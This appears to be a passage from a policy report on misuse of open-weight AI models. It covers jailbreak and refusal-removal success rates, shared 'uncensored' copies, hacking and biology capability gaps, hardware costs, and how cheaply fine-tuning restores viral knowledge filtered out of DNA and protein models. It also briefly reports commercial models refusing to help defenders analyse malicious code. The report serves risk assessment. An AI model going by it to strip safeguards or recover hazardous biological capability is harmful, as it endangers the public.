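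A base model is more useful to an attacker when the chat model is hard to tamper with. If the developer publishes both, the attacker can start from the base model and avoid any resistance that the developer added during fine-tuning. Moonshot published both versions of Kimi K2 in July 2025, while OpenAI published only the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Filtering the pretraining data protects both the base model and the chat model.

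### Chat models that refuse little

The French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. It published a base model and an instruction-following version, which it told users had no moderation mechanism. Anyone could download this assistant, which had never had meaningful safeguards.

More recent chat models usually refuse some requests, but not consistently. In mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser and didn't state a malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though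 less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they were useful.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar gap in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to build software attacks or break into a simulated network. An attacker could use either model for this kind of work without modifying it.

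Defenders also benefit from missing safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to stop extremists exploiting technology, ran a broader pilot test in 2026. It collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single question with no follow-up. *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the pilot, reports that 57% of the answers were full refusals. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning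 by AI agents and autonomous operations.

The sample included two models with their safeguards deliberately removed, which slightly lowered the refusal rate. Closed models didn't consistently do better than open ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Claude.

Developers disclose little about how they protect open-weight models. Casper and colleagues looked at ten popular language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. No developer reported training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing a tampered version of its model, gpt-oss. For four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, the developers didn't report filtering or curating training data for safety. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it.

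### Refusals that fail at the first attempt

Some models refuse direct requests but comply with them when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. In September 2025 CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it evaluated, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. The US models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

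CAISI published these results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that American AI "dominates", so it had a political interest in the comparison. But researchers at FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion about a later DeepSeek model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but 98–100% of the researchers' attacks succeeded after 15 minutes to two and a half hours of work. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

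An attacker who jailbreaks a model doesn't need to assemble training data or learn to fine-tune. Jailbreaking also works through a hosted service, so the attacker doesn't need powerful computers, but the company running the service can then monitor what they do.

Some open models refuse harmful requests more reliably. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks it had tried, and the model still refused most of the malicious hacking requests. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running it themselves can remove the refusals.

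### What the weakly safeguarded models can't do

How much capability an attacker gives up by using one of these models depends heavily on the subject. CAISI's tests from spring and summer 2026 compare two of them with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
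|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's code | 21.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the graduate-level science questions, the open models were at most about five points behind the best closed models. On the hacking tests, they scored about half as high or lower. Across all its tests, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models.

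Science scores are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Based on those scores, though, a new open-weight model with strong scientific knowledge may offer an attacker little that GLM-5.2 doesn't. An attacker could gain more by tampering with a model that is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so tamper resistance could matter more for that model.

Kimi K3 narrowed this gap a little in July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. In the Chrome test, Kimi K3 never ran the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the leading US models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average.

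### How many altered copies people have shared

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to do harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. It calls the techniques for reducing these risks immature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies highly motivated attackers as the greatest concern, but people who couldn't alter a model themselves can also use altered copies that others share.

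The earlier count of 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face included models whose developers never gave them safeguards. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models whose makers had removed the safeguards, and separately counts 8,164 copies that other people had compressed or converted to make them easier to run. Makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after removing safeguards became easier to automate.

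These figures are approximate. A language model classified the entries, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. 10a Labs counted entries on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, and didn't search other sites. The number is also of limited importance, because an attacker needs only one working copy. Repackaging mainly makes altered models hard to suppress, because copies usually remain under other accounts if Hugging Face removes the original.

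About 41% of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on laptops or ordinary graphics cards. People also alter larger models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that people have published hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss since its release. Anyone can now use those versions instead of a later model that is no better than gpt-oss.

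### Whether an altered copy matches the original

Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study of 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74.1% of such requests on average. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89% and 100%.

Removing refusals can also change other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions that a single maker had altered to remove refusals. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions about whether Polish companies' shares would rise or fall the following week. The original models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of altering them.

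The altered models followed the required format as reliably as the originals. But they predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticized their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen.

This is modest evidence, from one independent researcher and two mid-sized models. We can also learn little from it about lost ability, because none of the four models could predict share prices. A little extra optimism may not matter to a person asking factual questions, but it could matter more for an agent that has to decide when an attack is too risky to continue.

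Fafuła also found that the altered Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled users' instructions, so he had to discard the results and repeat the test with the correct file. Someone who downloads a copy may not notice such a fault. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that passes through many people's hands is more likely to contain harmful behavior that one of them added, including hidden triggers. A criminal who uses a stranger's altered model has to accept that risk or pay to check the model.

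OpenAI's own tampered version of gpt-oss did about as well on general tests as the original, so a skilled team can remove refusals without making the model much less capable. Volunteers have a harder time with very large models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the removal of safeguards from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and says people have removed them from other large models within days of release. It also says that results are uncertain at this scale and that performance often suffers.

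### Whether the strongest models are among those altered

Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests CAISI ran. Yet a month after its release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. An attacker who picks a well-known altered model may therefore miss a more capable one.

At least one altered copy of Kimi K3 is also available on Hugging Face. Its maker says it is less likely to refuse requests in English and Japanese, but the listing doesn't establish how much of the original's ability it retains. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't show how much ability altered copies of that model retain either, because CAISI tested only the version with its built-in safeguards.

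The original Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so few people could run the altered version themselves. Compressing the model would make it easier to run but would probably reduce its quality. An attacker who used a hosted version instead would have to trust whoever ran it.

Even if the altered copy performed poorly, an attacker interested in hacking could use the original Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop the testers. Moonshot has since reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but Kimi K3's weights are already public.

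## Whether older and smaller open models already have the hazardous capability

Because tamper resistance protects only the abilities that earlier open models lack, some people conclude that it comes too late, since the dangerous capability is already public. That argument has three premises:

- An existing open model is capable enough to help with the harm in question.
- Test scores are good evidence of this.
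- The remaining steps don't depend on having a better model.

Developers also compare a new model with existing open models when they decide whether to release its weights. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Meta. In chemistry and biology, it consistently scored at or below the level of the open models Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about gpt-oss.

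The fact that a model is no more capable than other open models doesn't show that the hazardous capability is already public. If none of them is capable enough to help with a particular harm, it would still be worthwhile to make the first open model that is capable enough resistant to tampering.

### How soon strong models reach ordinary computers

Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but the leading open models are too large for most people to run. The lag is longer for models that fit on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

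Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag on real tasks may be somewhat longer.

The open models that can run on a laptop have also improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. The best model's score on a general index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The gain came almost entirely from better models and heavier compression.

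Using a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms alone cut the price about 3-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper chips and competition between companies. If algorithms improved at that rate for harmful tasks too, after two years an attacker could do about nine times as much work on the same graphics card with a model of the same ability.

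These trends support the first premise, but only for general ability.

### What happens to dangerous capability as models grow

The best evidence on model size comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at FAR.AI, tested open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model with its safeguards intact and again after removing them.

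The researchers measured each model's knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but relate to weapons and attacks. They also measured compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answered, and multiplied the two to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". A model that knows 80% of the answers and complies with half of the requests scores 40%. The safety gap is how much this score rises when someone removes the safeguards.

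The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 with the only removal method that the researchers applied to every model size. This method used 51 training examples and at most 24 training steps.

| Parameters | Knowledge score | Compliance after removal | Combined score, safeguards intact | Combined score, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 58% | 1% | 33% |
| 3 billion | 66% | 70% | 2% | 47% |
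| 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0% | 53% |
| 70 billion | 82% | 78% | 15% | 64% |
| 405 billion | 85% | 80% | 3% | 68% |

The safety gap grew from 32 points in the smallest model to 65 in the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed the knowledge scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that larger models pose greater potential risks. This is evidence against the claim that small models are already good enough, but it is weaker than the doubling of the gap suggests. Part of the increase came from higher compliance, because the method for removing safeguards worked better on the larger models. A second method, which needs no training, brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 98% compliance and a combined score of 73%. With the same method, the 70-billion-parameter model reached a combined score of 81%, only 8 points higher, though it is almost nine times larger.

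A wider safety gap also doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model. The smallest Qwen models refused few dangerous requests even before tampering, so there was little for an attacker to remove. Between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, the gap grew by about 55 points, more than half of it because the larger model refused more with its safeguards intact. The score after removal, which is what matters to an attacker, rose by only about 22 points.

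The gap between small and large models depends on the subject. Guessing would score 25% on the knowledge questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's lead over guessing was about four-fifths of the largest model's in biology, but less than three-fifths in computer security. By this measure, a small model is a better substitute for a large one for someone looking for biological facts than for someone who wants to break into computers.

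The researchers call their combined score only a proxy, because a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. All the models date from 2024, and none had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Whether test scores show that a model is dangerous

Many models now outscore human experts on tests of practical biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best model in the original study of one virology test scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. The experts answered only a subset of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

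Beating the experts on these tests isn't enough to make a model dangerous, so it doesn't establish the first premise. The tests consist of separate questions about laboratory methods and faults, while making a weapon takes a long series of steps that all have to work. The biosecurity review and the Beam report both caution that a good score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole project.

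When every model beats the experts, the tests are also less useful for judging whether a newer model is more dangerous than an older one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up in biology. Either the newest model adds little in this field or the tests can no longer detect what it adds. The "already public" argument holds only if the newest model adds little.

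Public tests can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test may be harder, but its problems are much less likely to have been in a model's training data.

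### Whether models help novices in practice

Researchers can test the premises more directly by measuring whether a model helps people do a task. The largest gains so far are in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), biology novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The study was small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones. Ordinary novices might gain less, because most participants had that technical background and some had experience testing or prompting models.

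*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by contrast, describes a randomized laboratory trial that found no clear benefit from language models. Novices had 39 four-hour sessions available over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how researchers build a virus from genetic material. One group could use leading language models, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

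The models in the trial came from the same period as those that were already outscoring virologists on written tests. High scores therefore didn't lead to a clear advantage in the lab, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn.

Open models have since caught up with that generation. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 and o3 from April 2025. So the level of help that novices had in the trial is probably publicly available now. But if that level isn't enough to make a novice dangerous, open models may not have crossed the danger threshold yet, and tamper resistance on the first one to cross it would not be too late.

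The answer depends on why the novices struggled. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If no model can teach that skill, a better model wouldn't help novices much, and tamper resistance would prevent little harm. If a better model can teach it, perhaps by watching the work and correcting mistakes, the third premise is false and tamper resistance could matter a great deal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis arguing that people have overstated this barrier and that the studies therefore understate the risk.

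The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model. The review suggests that the benefit may depend on the user's expertise and on the software that lets a model plan and use tools. Better software can make an old model more useful years after its release, which supports the view that the capability is already public.

### Different thresholds for different harms

Fraud and phishing probably require the least capability, because even an 8-billion-parameter model can write plausible messages in large numbers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that hosted services can put hidden markers in their models' output, while anyone running an open model can leave them out. Any open model, old or new, gives fraudsters this advantage. Making the next open model resistant to tampering would do almost nothing to stop phishing, although a stronger model might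 still improve frauds that involve long conversations.

For software flaws, the threshold for hazardous capability changes over time. Once defenders have used a model to find and fix a set of flaws, that model is less useful for attacking up-to-date software, but an older model can still be effective against systems that nobody has updated. UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3, which is already public, can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

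Newer models are still better at attacking well-maintained software. When testers asked models to build attacks on Chrome's code, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July 2026, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier. In August, Z.ai's own tests ranked GLM-5.3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Making GLM-5.3 resistant to tampering could therefore have limited access to capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacked, but only until another open model caught up.

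For biological weapons, the threshold is more stable because protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than patching software. Once an open model gives a novice enough help, it will probably remain dangerous for years. Until open models reach that point, tamper resistance may be more valuable here than for the other two harms, but the uplift studies leave it uncertain whether they already have. Models trained on biological data have separate thresholds.

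### The hardware needed to run large and small models

An attacker has to be able to run a model to use its capabilities, and the main limit is memory. A computer has to hold all of the weights, and each weight takes up to two bytes in most published models. People can compress weights to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, which is apparently how Z.ai serves it, and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests.

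Smaller models need much less hardware. Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes, even though they are already stored at a little over half a byte each. Twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold them, but the 64 or more that Moonshot recommends leave room for the computation and make the model faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters. At one byte per weight, it would fill half the memory of a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A 32-billion-parameter model at half a byte per weight needs 16 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card.

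The table assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour, and that a home computer uses 0.8 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Cost of running for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 gigabytes | 64 rented chips | $3,072 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 gigabytes | 8 rented chips | $384 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | One gaming card, under $2,500 to buy | About $3 |

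A criminal service could spread the cost of 64 chips over many customers, because a cluster that size can answer many requests at once, but a lone attacker would leave most of its capacity idle. Renting chips also gives the provider a record of who is paying, which running a model on a gaming card at home does not.

Very large models are also harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on an eight-chip machine. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, they needed a separate procedure that used a compressed copy, and they never produced a good version with the method that needs no training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that misuse of the largest open models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced groups.

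A weaker model can be much cheaper for tasks it can manage. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on security tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek cost an average of $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude.

A small model may cost less per success than a large one, even on tasks where it usually fails. Suppose, with invented success rates, that Kimi K3 completes a job in one attempt out of ten and takes two hours per attempt. Each attempt costs $256, so a success costs $2,560 on average. A model on a gaming card succeeds once in 100 attempts and takes ten hours per attempt, so the electricity for one success costs about $120. Including the price of the card, the first success costs about $2,620, but each further success costs only about $120.

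The small model's price is low, but it needs about six weeks of continuous running for each success, compared with 20 hours for Kimi K3. As with gpt-oss's repeated attempts at hacking puzzles, that may suit someone searching code in private but not someone attacking a live network. The low price also doesn't matter if the small model can't do the job at all.

Whether an attacker can already get a capability from public models depends partly on the attacker's hardware. A new 32-billion-parameter model that only matches last year's trillion-parameter models adds nothing for a state laboratory, but it could add a lot for someone with one gaming graphics card. Meta compared its programming model with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, which are both too large for such a card. To learn what the release added for that person, Meta would have had to compare its model with gpt-oss-20b and other models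 of similar size.

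## Specialized scientific models as an alternative route

Models that learn from DNA, proteins or chemical structures are another open route to hazardous biology, and most are small enough to run on a single chip. They reduce the value of protecting a language model against tampering only if they can give an attacker the same help.

### What scientific models do

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. DNA is a chain built from four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and the model predicts the next letter. People can use it to continue a sequence or estimate how a mutation will affect an organism. ESM-2, from Meta, learns from proteins, which are chains of amino acids, by filling in missing ones. Chemical models often start from a protein and propose small molecules that might bind to it, an early step in finding a drug.

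| Kind of model | What the user supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | A question or task in ordinary words | Text, code or actions on a computer |
| DNA model | A genetic sequence | More sequence, or a score for a mutation |
| Protein model | A chain of amino acids | Likely amino acids, a score or a predicted shape |
| Chemical model | A target, such as a protein | Candidate molecules |

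Scientific models are also much smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts most of them between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2 comes in versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion version takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

Using these models takes more expertise, though. A language model can explain its answer and respond to follow-up questions, but Evo 2 returns a string of letters or a number. The user has to know which sequence to start from, whether the result makes sense and what to do with it in a laboratory.

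A handful of companies make the leading language models, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions make biological models. Most do so for good reasons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which suggested a possible treatment.

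### Substitutes for a language model, or complements to it

A scientific model is a substitute for a tampered language model if having it makes the language model worth less to an attacker, and a complement if having it makes the language model worth more. The table uses invented values for two attackers who can download a scientific model for free.

| Attacker | Scientific model alone | Language model alone | Both |
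|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $0 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Trained biologist | $40,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |

The novice can't use a scientific model alone, but can get some use out of it with a language model to choose sequences, write the code and interpret the results. The two models are therefore complements, and the language model is worth $5,000 to the novice with the scientific model, compared with $2,000 without it. Tamper resistance on the language model could then cost the novice up to $5,000 instead of $2,000, but the novice would also be willing to spend more on tampering.

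The biologist already knows how to use the scientific model, which partly substitutes for the language model. The language model is worth $10,000 to this attacker without the scientific model but only $5,000 with it. The scientific model therefore halves the most value that tamper resistance can deny the attacker.

Many biologists understand the science but don't write code. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have made computational biology more accessible, since a researcher can give general directions and let the agent write, run and correct the code. A language model may greatly increase the usefulness of biological software to a biologist who couldn't otherwise run it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, similarly argues that connecting biological tools to general-purpose AI could lower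 the barriers to misuse.

Language models can also help people remove the safeguards from scientific models, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Much of that work is ordinary programming, so a language model may help with it even if its own safeguards are intact.

How much the novice would gain is uncertain, because a model that returns genetic sequences wouldn't have made the novices in the eight-week laboratory trial any better at the practical work. If the novice can't do that work, having both models may help very little.

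### How common safeguards are

In 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of AI-enabled biological tools. According to Zakaria, they collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then examined 57 of the most advanced more closely, assessing how mature and available each tool was and whether it had capabilities that someone could misuse.

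RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools (at least eight) are open source. Research groups in 24 countries made the 57 tools, and most were less than 18 months old at the time of the research.

The researchers picked these tools for their advanced capabilities, so the 23% rated red is weak evidence about the other thousand or so. The ratings also don't measure what someone could do with a tool. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly points out that catalogues in general record that a model exists, how large it is and whether it has safeguards, but not necessarily what it enables.

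Epoch AI's survey covers far more models in less depth. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers that introduced biological AI models from about September 2024 onwards and found roughly 34,000 results. Language models then filtered the papers and extracted details of 1,196 models. People reviewed 72 notable models and checked every model for which the survey reported a safeguard.

Only 3.2% of the models in the survey had any documented safeguard. Among the leading general-purpose language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. That 1.4% is about 17 models, roughly six of which had filtered training data. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes an earlier Epoch AI survey of more than 360 models that found safeguards on fewer than 3%, though the most capable models tended to have more.

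These figures partly overstate the neglect, because many of the models have no obvious harmful use and don't need safeguards. The figures may also miss safeguards that developers never wrote about, since the manual check covered only models already listed as having one. But they show that an attacker who wants a biological model without safeguards usually doesn't have to remove any. Developers had released the weights of about 23% of the models and the training data for about 46%. The training data would help someone recreate a model whose weights are private.

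The danger posed by the available models is less clear. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, found that studies of the subject were often speculative or limited in method. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra was more concerned about open-source tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

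### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is the best-known scientific model with a safeguard in its training data. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to keep the open model from helping anyone design viruses that infect people. They kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences, along with sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

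In 2025, two groups tested whether fine-tuning could undo Evo 2's exclusion, both using the 7-billion-parameter version. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used four high-end chips to fine-tune it on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people, then tested it on 12 genomes it hadn't seen.

Perplexity, the measure used, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. With four letters to choose from, blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4. The original model scored 3.83 on the unseen genomes, close to guessing. Fine-tuning lowered this to 3.55. A control model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, the score fell to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was probably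 specific to those genomes.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape the immune system, which neither the original nor the fine-tuned model had seen. Given one such mutation and one without that effect, the fine-tuned model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original did no better than chance, while a tool built for this task was right about 80% of the time.

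Fine-tuning restored some ability, but an attacker who could get the specialized tool would have no reason to tamper with Evo 2 for this purpose. The researchers note that a fine-tuned Evo 2 might be useful for many other tasks. They had to cut the maximum sequence length it could process from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have weakened it, and they didn't test its ability to write new sequences.

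Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also measured the computing used. They compared the model's ranking of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after 28.9 chip-hours, which cost about $58 at $2 an hour. This approached the score of ESM-2, whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. But 0.16 is a weak match, and the test doesn't show that either model would be much use for designing a virus.

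Wei and colleagues also found some of this ability in Evo 2's internal activations before any fine-tuning. Leaving out the genomes had made the model's direct predictions poor but had not removed everything relevant that it had learned from other organisms.

### The same model with and without viruses

Neither group could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on the missing genomes, so neither could tell how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They pretrained models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, with and without viral proteins.

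Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering worked well. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. On proteins from other organisms, both sets of models gained about 0.23.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored the filtered models' ability to predict viral proteins. The table gives the cost at the researchers' price of $4 per chip-hour. The pretraining costs are estimates based on the 315 billion tokens each model was trained on.

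| Parameters | Pretraining | Recovery | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | About $900 | $1 to $1.50 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 650 million | About $4,500 | $14 to $15 | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | About $19,000 | $47 to $79 | 0.3% to 0.4% |

Restoring the two smallest models cost less than 15 cents. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict mutations cost roughly $16 to $23, less than restoring its ability to predict viral proteins. Recovery slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

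The recovery share grew with model size, whereas it shrank in Rathi and Radford's language models. Larger protein models learned faster from each token, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, about the largest training run in Epoch AI's survey, needed the same share as the 3-billion-parameter model, recovery would cost roughly $8,000 to $14,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, each of which they trained only once. The partial recovery of Evo 2 for $58 suggests that an attacker might often settle for a much cheaper, partial recovery.

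The researchers tested only ordinary fine-tuning, and they say cheaper attacks may exist. They also trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have made filtering more effective.

### Why a narrow exclusion may not last

Filtering out a niche topic seems to protect a model less durably than filtering out a whole field. Casper and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' results as an example.

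One likely reason is that related organisms have similar genomes. Wei and colleagues held one species out of the fine-tuning data and trained Evo 2 on its close relatives. In less than one chip-hour, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When they held out a whole group of more distantly related viruses, the model improved by only about 20% in one test and not significantly in the other. A developer who excludes a single dangerous species therefore gains little protection if its relatives' genomes are easy to obtain, while excluding a wider group forces an attacker to find more of the missing data.

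Excluding a narrow set of data also leaves the model with nearly everything it needs to learn the subject. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and fold by the same physical rules. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. Legitimate users could therefore restore some of the ability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models didn't regain hazardous knowledge when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

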